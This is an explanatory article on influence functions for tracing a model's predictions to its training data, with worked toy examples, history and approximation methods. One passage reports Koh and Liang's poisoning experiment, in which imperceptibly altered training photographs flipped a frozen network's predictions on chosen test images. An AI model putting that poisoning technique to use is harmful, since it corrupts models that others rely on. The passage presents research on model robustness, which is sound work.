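# Influence functions: tracing a model's prediction to its training data, and the 2017 comparison of a support vector machine with a neural network

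## The question and the concepts it needs

An influence function measures how fast a trained model changes as one of its training examples receives slightly more weight. Statisticians developed the idea around 1970 to find which observations a fitted result depends on. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning, where it is mainly used to trace a single prediction back to the training examples that influenced it.

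When a program trained on labelled photographs of fish and dogs correctly classifies a new photograph as a fish, we may want to know which training photographs led it to do so. Training-data attribution is the task of giving each training example a score for its contribution to one particular output of the model. The input that produced that output, here the new photograph, is called the query. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) define the task in much the same way for language models, whose training examples are pieces of text. They list debugging, selecting training data and paying the owners of that data as reasons for doing it.

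A more familiar kind of explanation holds the model fixed and asks which parts of the input mattered. One method covers patches of the photograph with grey squares and records how the prediction changes. If the probability of "fish" collapses when a square hides the white stripes, the stripes mattered. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this feature attribution and point out that it shares its basic techniques with attribution to training data. Hiding a patch of an image and deleting an image from the collection are the same operation on different objects. A map of important pixels may show that stripes count towards "fish" in this model, but it doesn't show which training photographs led to that, or whether the model would have learned it without them. Deleting a training photograph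 also takes more computation, because the model has to be trained again, whereas hiding a patch takes only one more run of the finished model.

### Ten photographs and one parameter

Suppose a small classifier learns to distinguish fish from dogs using ten photographs, its training examples: four orange fish, four brown dogs, one orange dog and one grey fish. Its only input is whether a photograph is mostly orange, and its only parameter is θ, a number that training adjusts. The classifier assigns an orange photograph the probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) of being a fish, and any other photograph the same probability of being a dog. At θ = 0, both probabilities are one half. As θ increases, the classifier associates orange more strongly with fish.

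The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. Here it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average loss over the ten photographs. Eight of them fit the pattern "orange means fish, otherwise dog" and two do not, so the average loss is lowest when the model gives the pattern's label a probability of 0.8, at θ ≈ 1.39. The average loss is 0.50 there, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0.

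The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises or falls as the parameter θ increases. At the trained value, each of the eight photographs that fit the pattern has a gradient of −0.2, meaning that a slightly larger θ would lower its loss. The orange dog and the grey fish each have a gradient of +0.8. Training has reached the minimum because the ten gradients add up to zero (8 × −0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 0). Removing any one photograph would make the sum nonzero.

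How far θ then moves depends on the curvature of the average loss. With one parameter, this is an ordinary second derivative. Here it is 0.16, so raising θ by 0.5 from its best value adds about 0.02 to the average loss. With many parameters, the gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and the second derivatives form a square table called the Hessian, with one row and one column per parameter. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian's role as "resistance". Along a direction of high curvature, a small move raises the other examples' losses steeply, so one example can shift the model only a little. A second parameter in the toy classifier could be for a feature that only one of the ten photographs has, such as a human hand. The other nine photographs have the same loss whatever this parameter's value. Its curvature is 0.016 when the parameter starts at zero, a tenth of the earlier figure,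 so the photograph with the hand can move it with almost no resistance.

The direct way to learn what an example contributed is to delete it, train the model again on the rest, and compare the loss on the query before and after. This is called leave-one-out retraining. For the ten photographs, it takes only arithmetic. The query here is a new picture of an orange fish.

| Photograph removed | Probability of "fish" for the query | Loss on the query | Change in loss |
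|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.800 | 0.223 | – |
| one orange fish | 0.778 | 0.251 | +0.028 |
| one brown dog | 0.778 | 0.251 | +0.028 |
| the orange dog | 0.889 | 0.118 | −0.105 |
| the grey fish | 0.889 | 0.118 | −0.105 |

An example is helpful if removing it would raise the loss on the query, and harmful if removing it would lower the loss. The brown dogs help the model classify a fish exactly as much as the orange fish do, because both kinds of photograph support the same rule. The grey fish is harmful even though it has the right label. So neither resemblance to the query nor a shared label is enough to show whether an example helped, even in a model this simple.

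With larger models, retraining takes too much computation, because each example tested needs its own training run. Testing every photograph in a collection of 1,800 requires 1,800 further runs. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution for large models, tested 50 training examples for GPT2-small, a small language model, on a training set of only 1,024 text sequences. Two runs on identical data can end differently because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, and this variation can easily hide the effect of deleting one example. The experiment therefore used 50 random seeds and trained one complete model and 50 reduced ones for each, which took 2,550 runs. Testing all 1,024 sequences this way would take 51,250. Sindlinger and colleagues call the procedure infeasible for language models of ordinary size, which is why researchers want an estimate that needs no retraining.

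### Neighbours, margins and frozen layers

In 2017, Koh and Liang compared a support vector machine with a neural network. The simplest point of reference for both is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which does no fitting. It stores the training photographs and gives a query the label of the closest one, or the majority label among the closest few. "Closest" usually means the smallest Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences between two images. When a single neighbour decides the label, attribution is trivial because only removing that neighbour can change the answer.

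People often look up a query's nearest neighbours to judge which training data mattered for other kinds of model as well. Koh and Liang object that distance doesn't account for the effect of training. The toy classifier supports their objection, because the brown dogs help as much as the orange fish, even though only the fish match the query in the model's one feature.

A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary, placed so that the gap between it and the closest examples on either side, called the margin, is as wide as possible. Real classes overlap, so the usual version allows examples inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary but penalizes them. The penalty is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is the model's score for the example, counted as positive on the correct side of the boundary. The loss is zero when s is 1 or more and rises linearly as s falls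 below 1. The examples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary are called support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. In the standard formulation, a dog photograph far out on the dogs' side could be removed from the training set without changing the result.

In its basic form the boundary is flat. To obtain a curved one, the machine scores a query by its similarity to each of the support vectors: it multiplies each similarity by a weight that training has set, adds the results for the fish, subtracts those for the dogs, and adds a constant. A common choice of similarity is the radial basis function, or RBF,

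exp(−g·d²),

where d is the Euclidean distance between the two images and g is a positive number fixed in advance. With g = 1, two identical images have similarity 1. At distance 1 the similarity is 0.37, at distance 2 it is 0.018, and at distance 3 about 0.0001. The distance triples between the first of these steps and the last, and the similarity shrinks by a factor of about 3,000. A smaller g stretches the scale: with g = 0.25, the value 0.37 belongs to distance 2 instead of distance 1. A support vector machine with this similarity is an RBF SVM.

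The neural network in the comparison was Inception v3, an image classifier that ranked among the best of its time. It passes an image through a long series of layers. The early layers turn pixels into simple features, later ones combine these into more complex features, and the last layer converts the final features into a probability for each class. The layers have millions of parameters in total, far too many to estimate from a small collection of photographs. A common remedy is to take a network already trained on a large collection, keep its layers fixed, and train only a new last layer on the new photographs. The result is a frozen network. Koh and Liang did this with 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. As they note, training the new layer is then a logistic regression on the features that the fixed layers produce. The ten-photograph classifier above is also a logistic regression,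 but on a single hand-picked feature.

### From the jackknife to neural networks

The idea of slightly changing an example's weight instead of deleting it predates its use in machine learning. Statisticians had long used the jackknife to judge how reliable an estimate is. They left out each observation in turn, recomputed the estimate, and looked at how much the results varied. Jaeckel (1972) observed in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, that omitting an observation gives it a weight of zero. He proposed giving it only slightly less weight than the others and studying the limit as the reduction goes to zero, which replaces the recomputation with a derivative.

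A simple average shows how well the derivative approximates the effect of deleting an observation. The mean of 2, 3, 4 and 11 is 5. Jaeckel's derivative of the mean with respect to one observation's weight is that observation minus the mean, so 11 has an influence of 6, and 4 has an influence of −1. Each number has a weight of one quarter, so the derivative predicts that removing the 11 will lower the mean by 6/4, or 1.5. The mean of the remaining three numbers is 3, a fall of 2. The derivative is exact for tiny changes in weight, but here it underestimates the effect of a full deletion by a quarter. With a thousand observations the same error would be a tenth of one per cent, and Jaeckel showed that for many estimates the two kinds of jackknife agree as the sample grows.

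Jaeckel also considered estimates that solve an equation, as the parameters of most fitted models do. The influence of an observation on such an estimate is minus the observation's term in the equation, divided by an average slope. This is the one-parameter form of the formula Koh and Liang later used.

Frank Hampel defined the underlying derivative in 1968 and named it the influence curve because it describes how adding a little data at a given point changes an estimate. The standard reference is his 1974 paper, *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*. Robust estimation seeks estimates that a few extreme observations cannot change much, and the influence curve can be used to test for this. The mean fails the test because its influence curve grows without limit as an observation moves outward, so one bad reading can shift the mean by any amount.

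Regression gave the idea a more everyday use. An analyst who fits a line or a plane to data wants to know whether the result hangs on one or two cases. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how far the whole set of fitted coefficients moves when one case is deleted. Taken literally, this would require n + 1 regressions for n cases. Cook showed that, for least squares, the quantities from the one complete regression give the exact answer:

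D = (t²/p) × (variance of the fitted value / variance of the residual).

Here p is the number of coefficients, and t is the case's residual (the gap between its observed and fitted values) divided by the residual's standard error. The ratio of variances is large for cases whose position in the data gives them unusual leverage over the fit.

One of Cook's two examples related American employment to six economic variables for the sixteen years from 1947 to 1962. The regression fitted 1956 worst, but 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, had the greatest effect on the coefficients (D = 0.61, against 0.23 for 1956). An outlier therefore need not be influential. Cook also extended the measure to the model's prediction at any chosen point, which addresses the same question as the one about the fish, but for a regression.

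The datasets in this tradition were small. Cook's other example had thirteen observations. *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) extended the work to groups of cases, with an example from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida. Koh and Liang describe that work as involving 24 data points and 10 parameters. Exact answers can be computed at such sizes, and researchers concentrated on finding them, or on describing the error where they could not. Koh and Liang cite a later book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982), for the influence formula.

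Machine learning made little use of influence functions before 2017, apart from some work on kernel methods and generalised linear models. Koh and Liang name two obstacles. The second derivatives take a lot of computation, and the theory assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum, which neural networks do not have. Their contribution was mostly to make the old formula usable under these conditions. They showed how to approximate it without writing out the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. One of their tests was a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. Its Hessian would have more than 61 million entries. They then applied the method to two models that violate its assumptions, a support vector machine, whose hinge loss is not smooth, and a small neural network that had not finished training, and compared the estimates with the results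 of actual retraining.

Koh and Liang also used influence for more purposes than Cook, who wanted to protect an analyst from a misleading regression. They used it to find mislabelled emails in a spam filter's training data, to alter training images imperceptibly so that a model would misclassify a chosen test image, and to study how a model arrives at its answers. For the last of these, they gave the RBF SVM and the frozen Inception network the same photograph of a fish. Both classified it correctly but relied on very different training images.

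## From extra weight on one example to a change in a prediction

Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n in the average loss. To estimate the effect of removing that weight from an example z, Koh and Liang first vary the weight by a tiny amount ε and calculate how the trained parameters change. The derivation is a few lines of calculus, each of which requires an assumption about the model.

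### Deriving the formula

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the parameters are θ, let R(θ) be the average loss over the training set, and let θ̂ be the parameters at which R is lowest. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, so ∇L(z, θ) lists the slopes of the loss on z, one for each parameter. With extra weight ε on z, training minimizes

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε = 0 gives the original model, and ε = −1/n deletes z. Let the new minimum be θ̂ + Δ. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

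∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

This equation contains gradients at the new parameters, which nobody knows without retraining. The next step approximates them from quantities at the old parameters. If the loss has two derivatives, the gradient at θ̂ + Δ is roughly the gradient at θ̂ plus the Hessian times Δ. The hinge loss of a support vector machine fails this requirement, because it has a corner. For a smooth loss, the substitution gives

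∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0,

where H is the Hessian of R at θ̂. The substitution also produces a term containing ε times Δ. Since both are tiny, their product is negligible, and the derivation drops it.

The term ∇R(θ̂) vanishes if θ̂ is a true minimum of the average loss. If training stopped early, some gradient would be left over, and part of the computed shift would have nothing to do with z. What remains is HΔ ≈ −ε ∇L(z, θ̂). Solving it for Δ requires the inverse H⁻¹, the matrix that undoes multiplication by H. The inverse exists if the average loss curves upward in every direction around θ̂, which Koh and Liang ensure by assuming that R is strictly convex. If some direction were flat, the parameters could slide along it without changing the loss, and there would be no single new minimum to find. With all three assumptions in place,

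Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. Because of the minus sign, extra weight on z moves the parameters in a way that lowers the loss on z. H⁻¹ makes the move smaller in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

Koh and Liang describe their derivation as not fully rigorous. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same result using the implicit function theorem, which guarantees under suitable conditions that the minimum moves smoothly as ε changes.

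The chain rule turns the shift in parameters into a change in the loss on the query q. For a small shift, this change is the dot product of the query's gradient with Δ, meaning that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Setting ε = −1/n for a deletion cancels the minus sign:

predicted change in the loss on q when z is removed = (1/n) ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive value means z is helpful, and a negative value means it is harmful. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign because it gives the effect of adding weight. The two versions contain the same information, since adding a second copy of z and removing the existing one have equal and opposite effects to first order.

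We can also replace the loss on the query with any other quantity that depends smoothly on the parameters, such as the score for one class. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, compute the query's loss against the label the model predicted instead of the true one. A high influence score then means the training example supports the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

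For the ten-photograph classifier, the formula's predictions are close to the results of retraining. The classifier's Hessian is the single number 0.16, and the gradient for the query, a new orange fish, is −0.2. An orange fish in the training set also has a gradient of −0.2, so the predicted effect of removing it is (1/10) × (−0.2) × (−0.2) / 0.16 = +0.025. Retraining without it gave +0.028. For the orange dog, whose gradient is +0.8, the formula gives −0.100 and retraining gave −0.105.

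The formula applies to the photographs because the toy classifier meets all three assumptions. Han and colleagues note that deep neural networks are not guaranteed to meet them, because these networks are not convex and their training often stops early.

### Where a full deletion goes beyond the formula

Jaeckel's derivative underestimated the effect of deleting a number from a short list, even though the mean meets every assumption. This error also affects the predicted change in the loss on a query. Suppose a model estimates a number θ from the observations 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a loss of half the squared error, (θ − z)²/2. The best estimate is the mean, 3. The gradient for an observation is θ − z, which is −3 for the 6, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will change the estimate by (1/4) × (−3) = −0.75, to 2.25. The estimate actually falls to 2, the mean of the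 remaining observations.

Suppose the query is a test value of 2. Its loss before the deletion is 0.5, and its gradient is 3 − 2 = 1. The predicted change in loss is therefore 1 × (−0.75) = −0.75, which would bring the loss to −0.25, an impossible value for half a squared error. The true new loss is 0, a change of −0.5.

The formula makes two errors here. It understates how far the estimate moves, and it extends the query's loss along a straight line, although the true curve flattens as the estimate approaches 2. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) suggests correcting the second error by using influence only to estimate the new parameters, then computing the query's loss at those parameters. The table adds a second query, with a test value of 4, for which the deletion raises the loss.

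| Test value | Change from the formula | Change computed at the estimate 2.25 | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.75 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| 4 | +0.75 | +1.03 | +1.50 |

For the test value of 4, the two errors work in the same direction, and the formula predicts only half the true increase. For the test value of 2, they work in opposite directions, and the formula predicts too large a decrease. Koh and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they removed groups of examples from real datasets, where influence tended to understate increases in test loss but not decreases.

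The prediction understates the movement because the derivation dropped the term for the change in curvature. Deleting the 6 removes its share of the curvature as well as its pull on the estimate. That share was a quarter of the original curvature of 1, leaving 0.75. Dividing the predicted shift of −0.75 by 0.75 gives −1, the true answer.

This correction amounts to a Newton step, a jump to the minimum of the parabola (or its equivalent in many dimensions) that matches the slope and curvature of the remaining data's loss at the old parameters. For squared error the loss is itself a parabola, so the jump lands exactly on the retrained estimate. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, use the correction to improve influence estimates. For logistic regression and related models, it multiplies the estimated shift by

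1/(1 − h),

where h is the example's leverage, a measure of its share of the total curvature. For a mean of n numbers, h is 1/n. With four numbers the factor is 4/3, which turns 0.75 into 1.

For other losses, some error remains after the correction. Removing the orange dog from the ten photographs moves θ by 0.69, but the plain formula gives 0.50 and the corrected one gives 0.56. Neither estimate accounts for the fall in curvature from 0.16 to about 0.10 along the way. The prediction for the loss on the orange fish was still within 5 per cent, because the straight-line error happened to cancel most of the shortfall in θ.

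The error shrinks as the dataset grows because each example then has less weight and contributes less of the curvature. If one of n observations lies a distance d from the mean, removing it moves the mean by d/(n − 1), while the formula gives d/n. These differ by d/(n(n − 1)), so doubling a large dataset cuts the error to about a quarter but the shift only to about half.

A large n isn't enough to make the formula accurate when the model has many parameters. In logistic regression without a penalty on large parameters, the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters p, so the average leverage is p/n, and the formula is accurate when n is much larger than p. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) prove a more precise result for logistic regression on normally distributed inputs, assuming that p is well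 below the square root of n. When one random example is removed, the typical error in the parameters grows as p^(3/2)/n², up to logarithmic factors, so four times as many parameters means about eight times the error for the same n.

The photographs of dogs and fish from the 2017 comparison are far outside that range. The fixed layers of the Inception network produce 2,048 features for each photograph, but there are only 1,800 photographs, so without a penalty some directions in parameter space would have no curvature. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins trained a logistic regression on these features with penalties of different strengths, then compared the predicted effects of removing sets of training photographs with the results of retraining. The plain formula was accurate only with a strong penalty, which adds the same curvature in every direction and so reduces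 each photograph's share of the total. With weaker penalties it underestimated the effects, while the corrected version stayed close to the retraining results. They found the same pattern on four other datasets of images, emails and sound recordings.

The plain formula has the practical advantage of being additive, so the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of the predictions for its members. But real effects don't add up this way. Removing the 3 alone from the four numbers changes nothing, since it equals the mean, and the formula correctly predicts zero change. Removing both the 3 and the 6 lowers the mean to 1.5, but the separate predictions still sum to −0.75, which gives a predicted mean of 2.25.

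For many purposes, the order of the estimates matters more than their size. Koh and colleagues removed groups of 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training data from five datasets, retraining a logistic regression each time. The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match), although the predicted sizes were often far off. This agreement in ranking seems to depend on properties of real data rather than follow from the mathematics, since they also constructed artificial data on which influence and the more accurate Newton step gave opposite signs.

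### What influence adds to similarity

For logistic regression, the formula splits into factors that can be compared with plain similarity. Let x be the list of an example's features, such as its pixel values, and let its label y be +1 or −1. Let r be the probability that the trained model gives to the wrong label for this example. The gradient of the loss is then −r y x. Using the subscript q for the query, the predicted change in its loss when the example is removed becomes

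(1/n) × (y_q y) × r_q × r × (x_q · H⁻¹x).

The product y_q y is +1 if the two labels agree and −1 if they differ. The factor r_q is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it shrinks all the scores towards zero when the model gives the correct answer a probability close to 1. Without r and H⁻¹, the ranking would depend only on the labels and the dot product x_q · x, which measures similarity. If all input vectors have the same length, the nearest neighbour has the largest dot product.

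The factor r gives more weight to training examples on which the model does badly. Among the ten photographs, r is 0.2 for the eight that fit the pattern and 0.8 for the orange dog and the grey fish, so the formula gives these two four times as much influence as the others. Koh and Liang conclude that outliers can dominate a model's parameters. This can be a nuisance in a search for relevant examples, because the same few difficult examples may rank highest for many queries. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore rescale the gradients to equal length before comparing them. Their scores measure only how closely two examples' gradients align, and no longer estimate how much the loss would change.

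The matrix H⁻¹ accounts for how the other training examples limit the change in the model's parameters. When two images share a feature, it adds little to the influence of one on the other if thousands of other training images also have it, and much more if it is rare.

Koh and Liang examined both factors with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. They computed the influence of the training images on an arbitrary test image of a 7, then repeated the calculation with one or both factors left out. Without r, many images whose true score was near zero appeared highly influential. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either, and only the labels can determine the sign of the influence.

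According to the full formula, many training 7s were harmful to the classification of the test 7. Koh and Liang show one that a person would also read as a 7 but that looks very different in the features the model uses. They report similar results for other test images. This experiment compared the shortened formulas with the full one, not with retraining, so on its own it shows only how much each factor contributes. They tested the full formula separately, on a logistic regression for all ten digits. For the 500 training images with the most influence on one misclassified digit, the predicted changes in loss closely matched those from retraining.

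### How an image can harm another of the same class

Two pixels are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose one training image of a 7 has the pixel values (1, 0.2), with most of its ink in the first pixel, and the query is a 7 with the values (0.2, 1). Their dot product is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so plain similarity makes the training image helpful. Suppose also that most other training images have ink in both pixels or in neither, which gives a Hessian with large entries off the diagonal:

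H = [[2, 1.8], [1.8, 2]].

The scale of these numbers is arbitrary and doesn't affect the sign of the result. The product of the two images through H⁻¹ is about −1.41, so the training image is now harmful, even though it has the same label as the query and no pixel value is negative.

The reason becomes visible when each image is split into the ink that the two pixels have in common and the difference between them:

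(1, 0.2) = 0.6 × (1, 1) + 0.4 × (1, −1)

(0.2, 1) = 0.6 × (1, 1) − 0.4 × (1, −1)

The common part contributes +0.72 to the dot product and the difference contributes −0.32, for a total of 0.40. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each contribution by the curvature in its direction. Along (1, 1) the curvature is 3.8, because many images constrain the model's response to ink in both pixels. Along (1, −1) it is only 0.2, because few images show which of the two pixels matters more. The contributions become 0.72/3.8 = +0.19 and −0.32/0.2 = −1.60.

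Training on this image therefore mainly makes ink in the first pixel count more towards a 7 than ink in the second. The query has its ink in the second pixel, so this lowers its score. Removing the training image would lower the loss on the query.

Sindlinger and colleagues describe the same operation as whitening. They multiply each gradient by H^(−1/2), the matrix that gives H⁻¹ when applied twice, and then take an ordinary dot product. Whitening stretches the directions of low curvature and compresses those of high curvature. Influence is therefore a kind of similarity, measured after the training data have been used to rescale these directions. If the two image vectors are scaled to equal length, their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1 is 0.38 before whitening and −0.79 after it.

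### Changing an example instead of its weight

The score for a training example doesn't reveal which part of the example was responsible. Koh and Liang address this with a variant in which the example stays in the training set but its content changes. Let z′ be the altered version of z. Moving a weight of ε from z to z′ adds ε L(z′, θ) − ε L(z, θ) to the average loss, and the same derivation as before applies. A complete replacement corresponds to ε = 1/n, so

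Δ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ (∇L(z′) − ∇L(z)).

Replacing the 6 in the list 1, 2, 3, 6 with 7 changes that example's gradient from −3 to −4. The predicted shift in the mean is +0.25, and the new mean is 3.25. The prediction is exact this time because the list still has four numbers and the curvature stays the same.

The difference between z and z′ doesn't have to be small, because the formula treats only the weight moved between them as tiny. It can therefore also handle a replaced word or a corrected label. If someone relabels the orange dog as a fish, its gradient changes from +0.8 to −0.2. The formula predicts that the loss on the orange fish will fall by 0.125, and it falls by 0.118 when the model is retrained.

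For inputs that vary continuously, such as pixels, a further derivative gives the effect of a small change in each feature. The result is a list with one number per feature, which describes how fast the loss on the query would rise or fall if that feature of the training example increased:

−(1/n) ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z).

Here ∇ₓ∇L(z) is the table of how the gradient for z changes with each of z's input features. When z is an image, this produces a map of its pixels, much like the maps used to explain a finished model's decision. But this map shows how the pixels of a training image affect, through training, the model's prediction for a different image.

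Koh and Liang used such maps to alter training photographs of dogs and fish. They changed each pixel slightly in the direction that would raise the loss on a chosen test photograph, retrained the last layer of the frozen network, and repeated this 100 times. The changes were too small to alter the stored 8-bit image. Of 591 test photographs the network had originally classified correctly, they could flip the prediction for 335 (57 per cent) by altering just one of the 1,800 training photographs. With ten altered photographs for each target, they flipped the prediction for all but one. Because they retrained the last layer at every step, these are real changes in the network's predictions and not just estimates.

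Koh and Liang also used the variant to trace a fault they had planted in medical data. A logistic regression predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, using 127 features and about 20,000 patients. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the other 21, so that 3 of the remaining 4 children had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set.

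The cause wasn't obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. But for a misclassified child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The three who had been readmitted made the prediction worse, and the one who hadn't been readmitted made it better. This ranking didn't show which of the patients' features mattered. Koh and Liang applied the feature-level formula to the four children and found that the child indicator accounted for a significant part of their influence.

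## Computing the estimate without inverting the Hessian

For the ten photographs, H⁻¹ is just 1/0.16. With p parameters, the direct method is to build the p × p Hessian by adding up a contribution from each of the n training examples, and then invert it. Koh and Liang estimate that this takes about np² + p³ operations. For their handwritten-digit classifier, with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 images, that is about 3.4 trillion operations to build the Hessian and 0.5 trillion to invert it. The last layer of the frozen network, with 2,048 features and 1,800 photographs, needs only about 16 billion in total. But a network with ten million trainable parameters would need 10²¹ operations for the inversion alone, and its Hessian would take up 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

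### One vector per query

The influence formula (1/n) ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z) needs only the product of H⁻¹ with a gradient, never H⁻¹ itself. Because the Hessian is symmetric, we can apply H⁻¹ to either gradient and get the same result. Applying it to the training gradients would mean a separate calculation for each of the 55,000 images. Koh and Liang apply it to the query's gradient, which gives a single vector:

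s = H⁻¹ ∇L(q).

The predicted effect of removing z is then (1/n) s · ∇L(z), so each training example costs one gradient and one dot product.

Finding s means solving the equation Hs = v, where v is the query's gradient. Koh and Liang used two algorithms that do this by multiplying H by chosen vectors, without writing out H. Each product describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move in that vector's direction, so the gradients at two nearby points are enough to approximate it. A method Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes the product exactly, and for one training example it takes about as long as computing that example's gradient.

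The method of conjugate gradients turns the equation into a minimization. The function

½ t · Ht − v · t

has the gradient Ht − v, so it is lowest where Ht = v. Starting from t = 0, the algorithm moves to the lowest point along one direction, then chooses a new direction that doesn't undo the progress already made. Each step needs one product with the full Hessian, or about np operations. The answer is exact after p steps, and in practice a good approximation takes fewer.

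Solving for the two-pixel Hessian [[2, 1.8], [1.8, 2]] takes two steps. For the query (0.2, 1), the first step moves along the query itself and reaches (0.07, 0.37). The dot product with the training image (1, 0.2) is then +0.15, which is the plain similarity of 0.4 multiplied by the step length of 0.37, so the image still appears helpful. The second step reaches (−1.84, 2.16), and the dot product falls to its correct value of −1.41. Almost all of the error after the first step lay along (1, −1), the direction of low curvature. Stopping early can therefore hide the effect that distinguishes influence from similarity.

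### Sampling the curvature

On a large dataset, conjugate gradients is slow because every step goes through all the training examples. Koh and Liang's other algorithm, which later papers call LiSSA, adapts a method by Naman Agarwal and colleagues and uses only one randomly chosen example per step. It starts with s₀ = v and repeats

s_j = v + (I − H_j) s_{j−1},

where I is the identity matrix and H_j is the Hessian of the loss on the example drawn at step j. With the full Hessian in place of H_j, the estimate would stop changing once s = v + s − Hs, which means Hs = v. The sampled Hessians equal H on average, so the average of many such estimates approaches the same answer.

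Suppose there is one parameter, v = 1, and the loss has a second derivative of 0.2 on half of the training examples and 0.8 on the other half. The average is H = 0.5, so the correct value of H⁻¹v is 2.

| Step | Estimate with H = 0.5 | Second derivative drawn | Estimate with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.8 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.2 | 2.088 |

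With the full Hessian, the error halves at every step. Sampling makes the estimate fluctuate, so Koh and Liang run the recursion several times and average the results. Convergence is slow when curvature is low. If H were 0.01, each step would remove only 1 per cent of the remaining error, and it would take about 460 steps to get within 1 per cent of the answer.

The recursion does not converge if the curvature is too high. With a curvature of 3, the error doubles and changes sign at each step, so the estimates are 1, −1, 3, −5, while the correct answer is 1/3. Koh and Liang therefore assume that no training example has a curvature above 1 in any direction. When this assumption is false, they divide the loss by a constant, which leaves the best parameters unchanged. Dividing by 6 reduces the curvature from 3 to 0.5. The recursion then converges to 2, and dividing that by 6 gives 1/3. For a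 linear model with bounded inputs, a safe constant is easy to calculate. For other models, Koh and Liang try different values until the recursion converges.

For the digit classifier, Koh and Liang averaged 10 runs of 5,000 steps. These 50,000 draws are fewer than the 55,000 training images, so some images were never used to calculate s. The influence estimates still agreed well with retraining. A single run gave noisier estimates but still identified the most influential images. The whole calculation takes about np + 50,000p operations, or 0.8 billion, compared with 3.9 trillion for the direct route counted in the same way. They found it significantly faster than conjugate gradients. For greater stability, especially in neural networks, they suggest drawing a small batch of examples at each step.

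### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

Both algorithms assume that the loss curves upward in every direction, but in a neural network that hasn't finished training, it may curve downward in some. Damping corrects this by adding a small positive number λ to each entry on the Hessian's diagonal. This raises the curvature by λ in every direction, so λ has to be larger than the strongest downward curvature. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a small convolutional network that hadn't converged.

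Damping has little effect where the curvature is much larger than λ, but it considerably shrinks the contribution of low-curvature directions. In the two-pixel example, λ = 0.2 raises the curvatures from 3.8 and 0.2 to 4.0 and 0.4. The first contribution barely changes, from +0.19 to +0.18, but the second halves from −1.60 to −0.80, so the total shrinks from −1.41 to −0.62. Once λ exceeds about 2.7, the total is positive and the harmful training image appears helpful. With a very large λ, the ranking depends only on the dot products of the gradients, not on the Hessian. Damping also changes what the estimate measures, because it penalizes moving away from the trained parameters.

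Another remedy replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which has no negative curvature. A network's loss is a curved function of its outputs, and the outputs are a curved function of the parameters. G keeps only the first source of curvature and treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, write the Hessian as H = G + R, where the remainder R contains the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters, weighted by the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs.

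Take a network with one parameter whose output is θ², and a loss of half the squared error, (θ² − y)²/2. The second derivative is

4θ² + 2(θ² − y),

where the first term is G and the second is R. For θ = 1 and a label y of 4, G is 4 and R is −6, so H is −2. If we used H in the influence formula, giving this example more weight would move θ in the direction that raises the example's own loss. With G, θ moves in the direction that lowers it.

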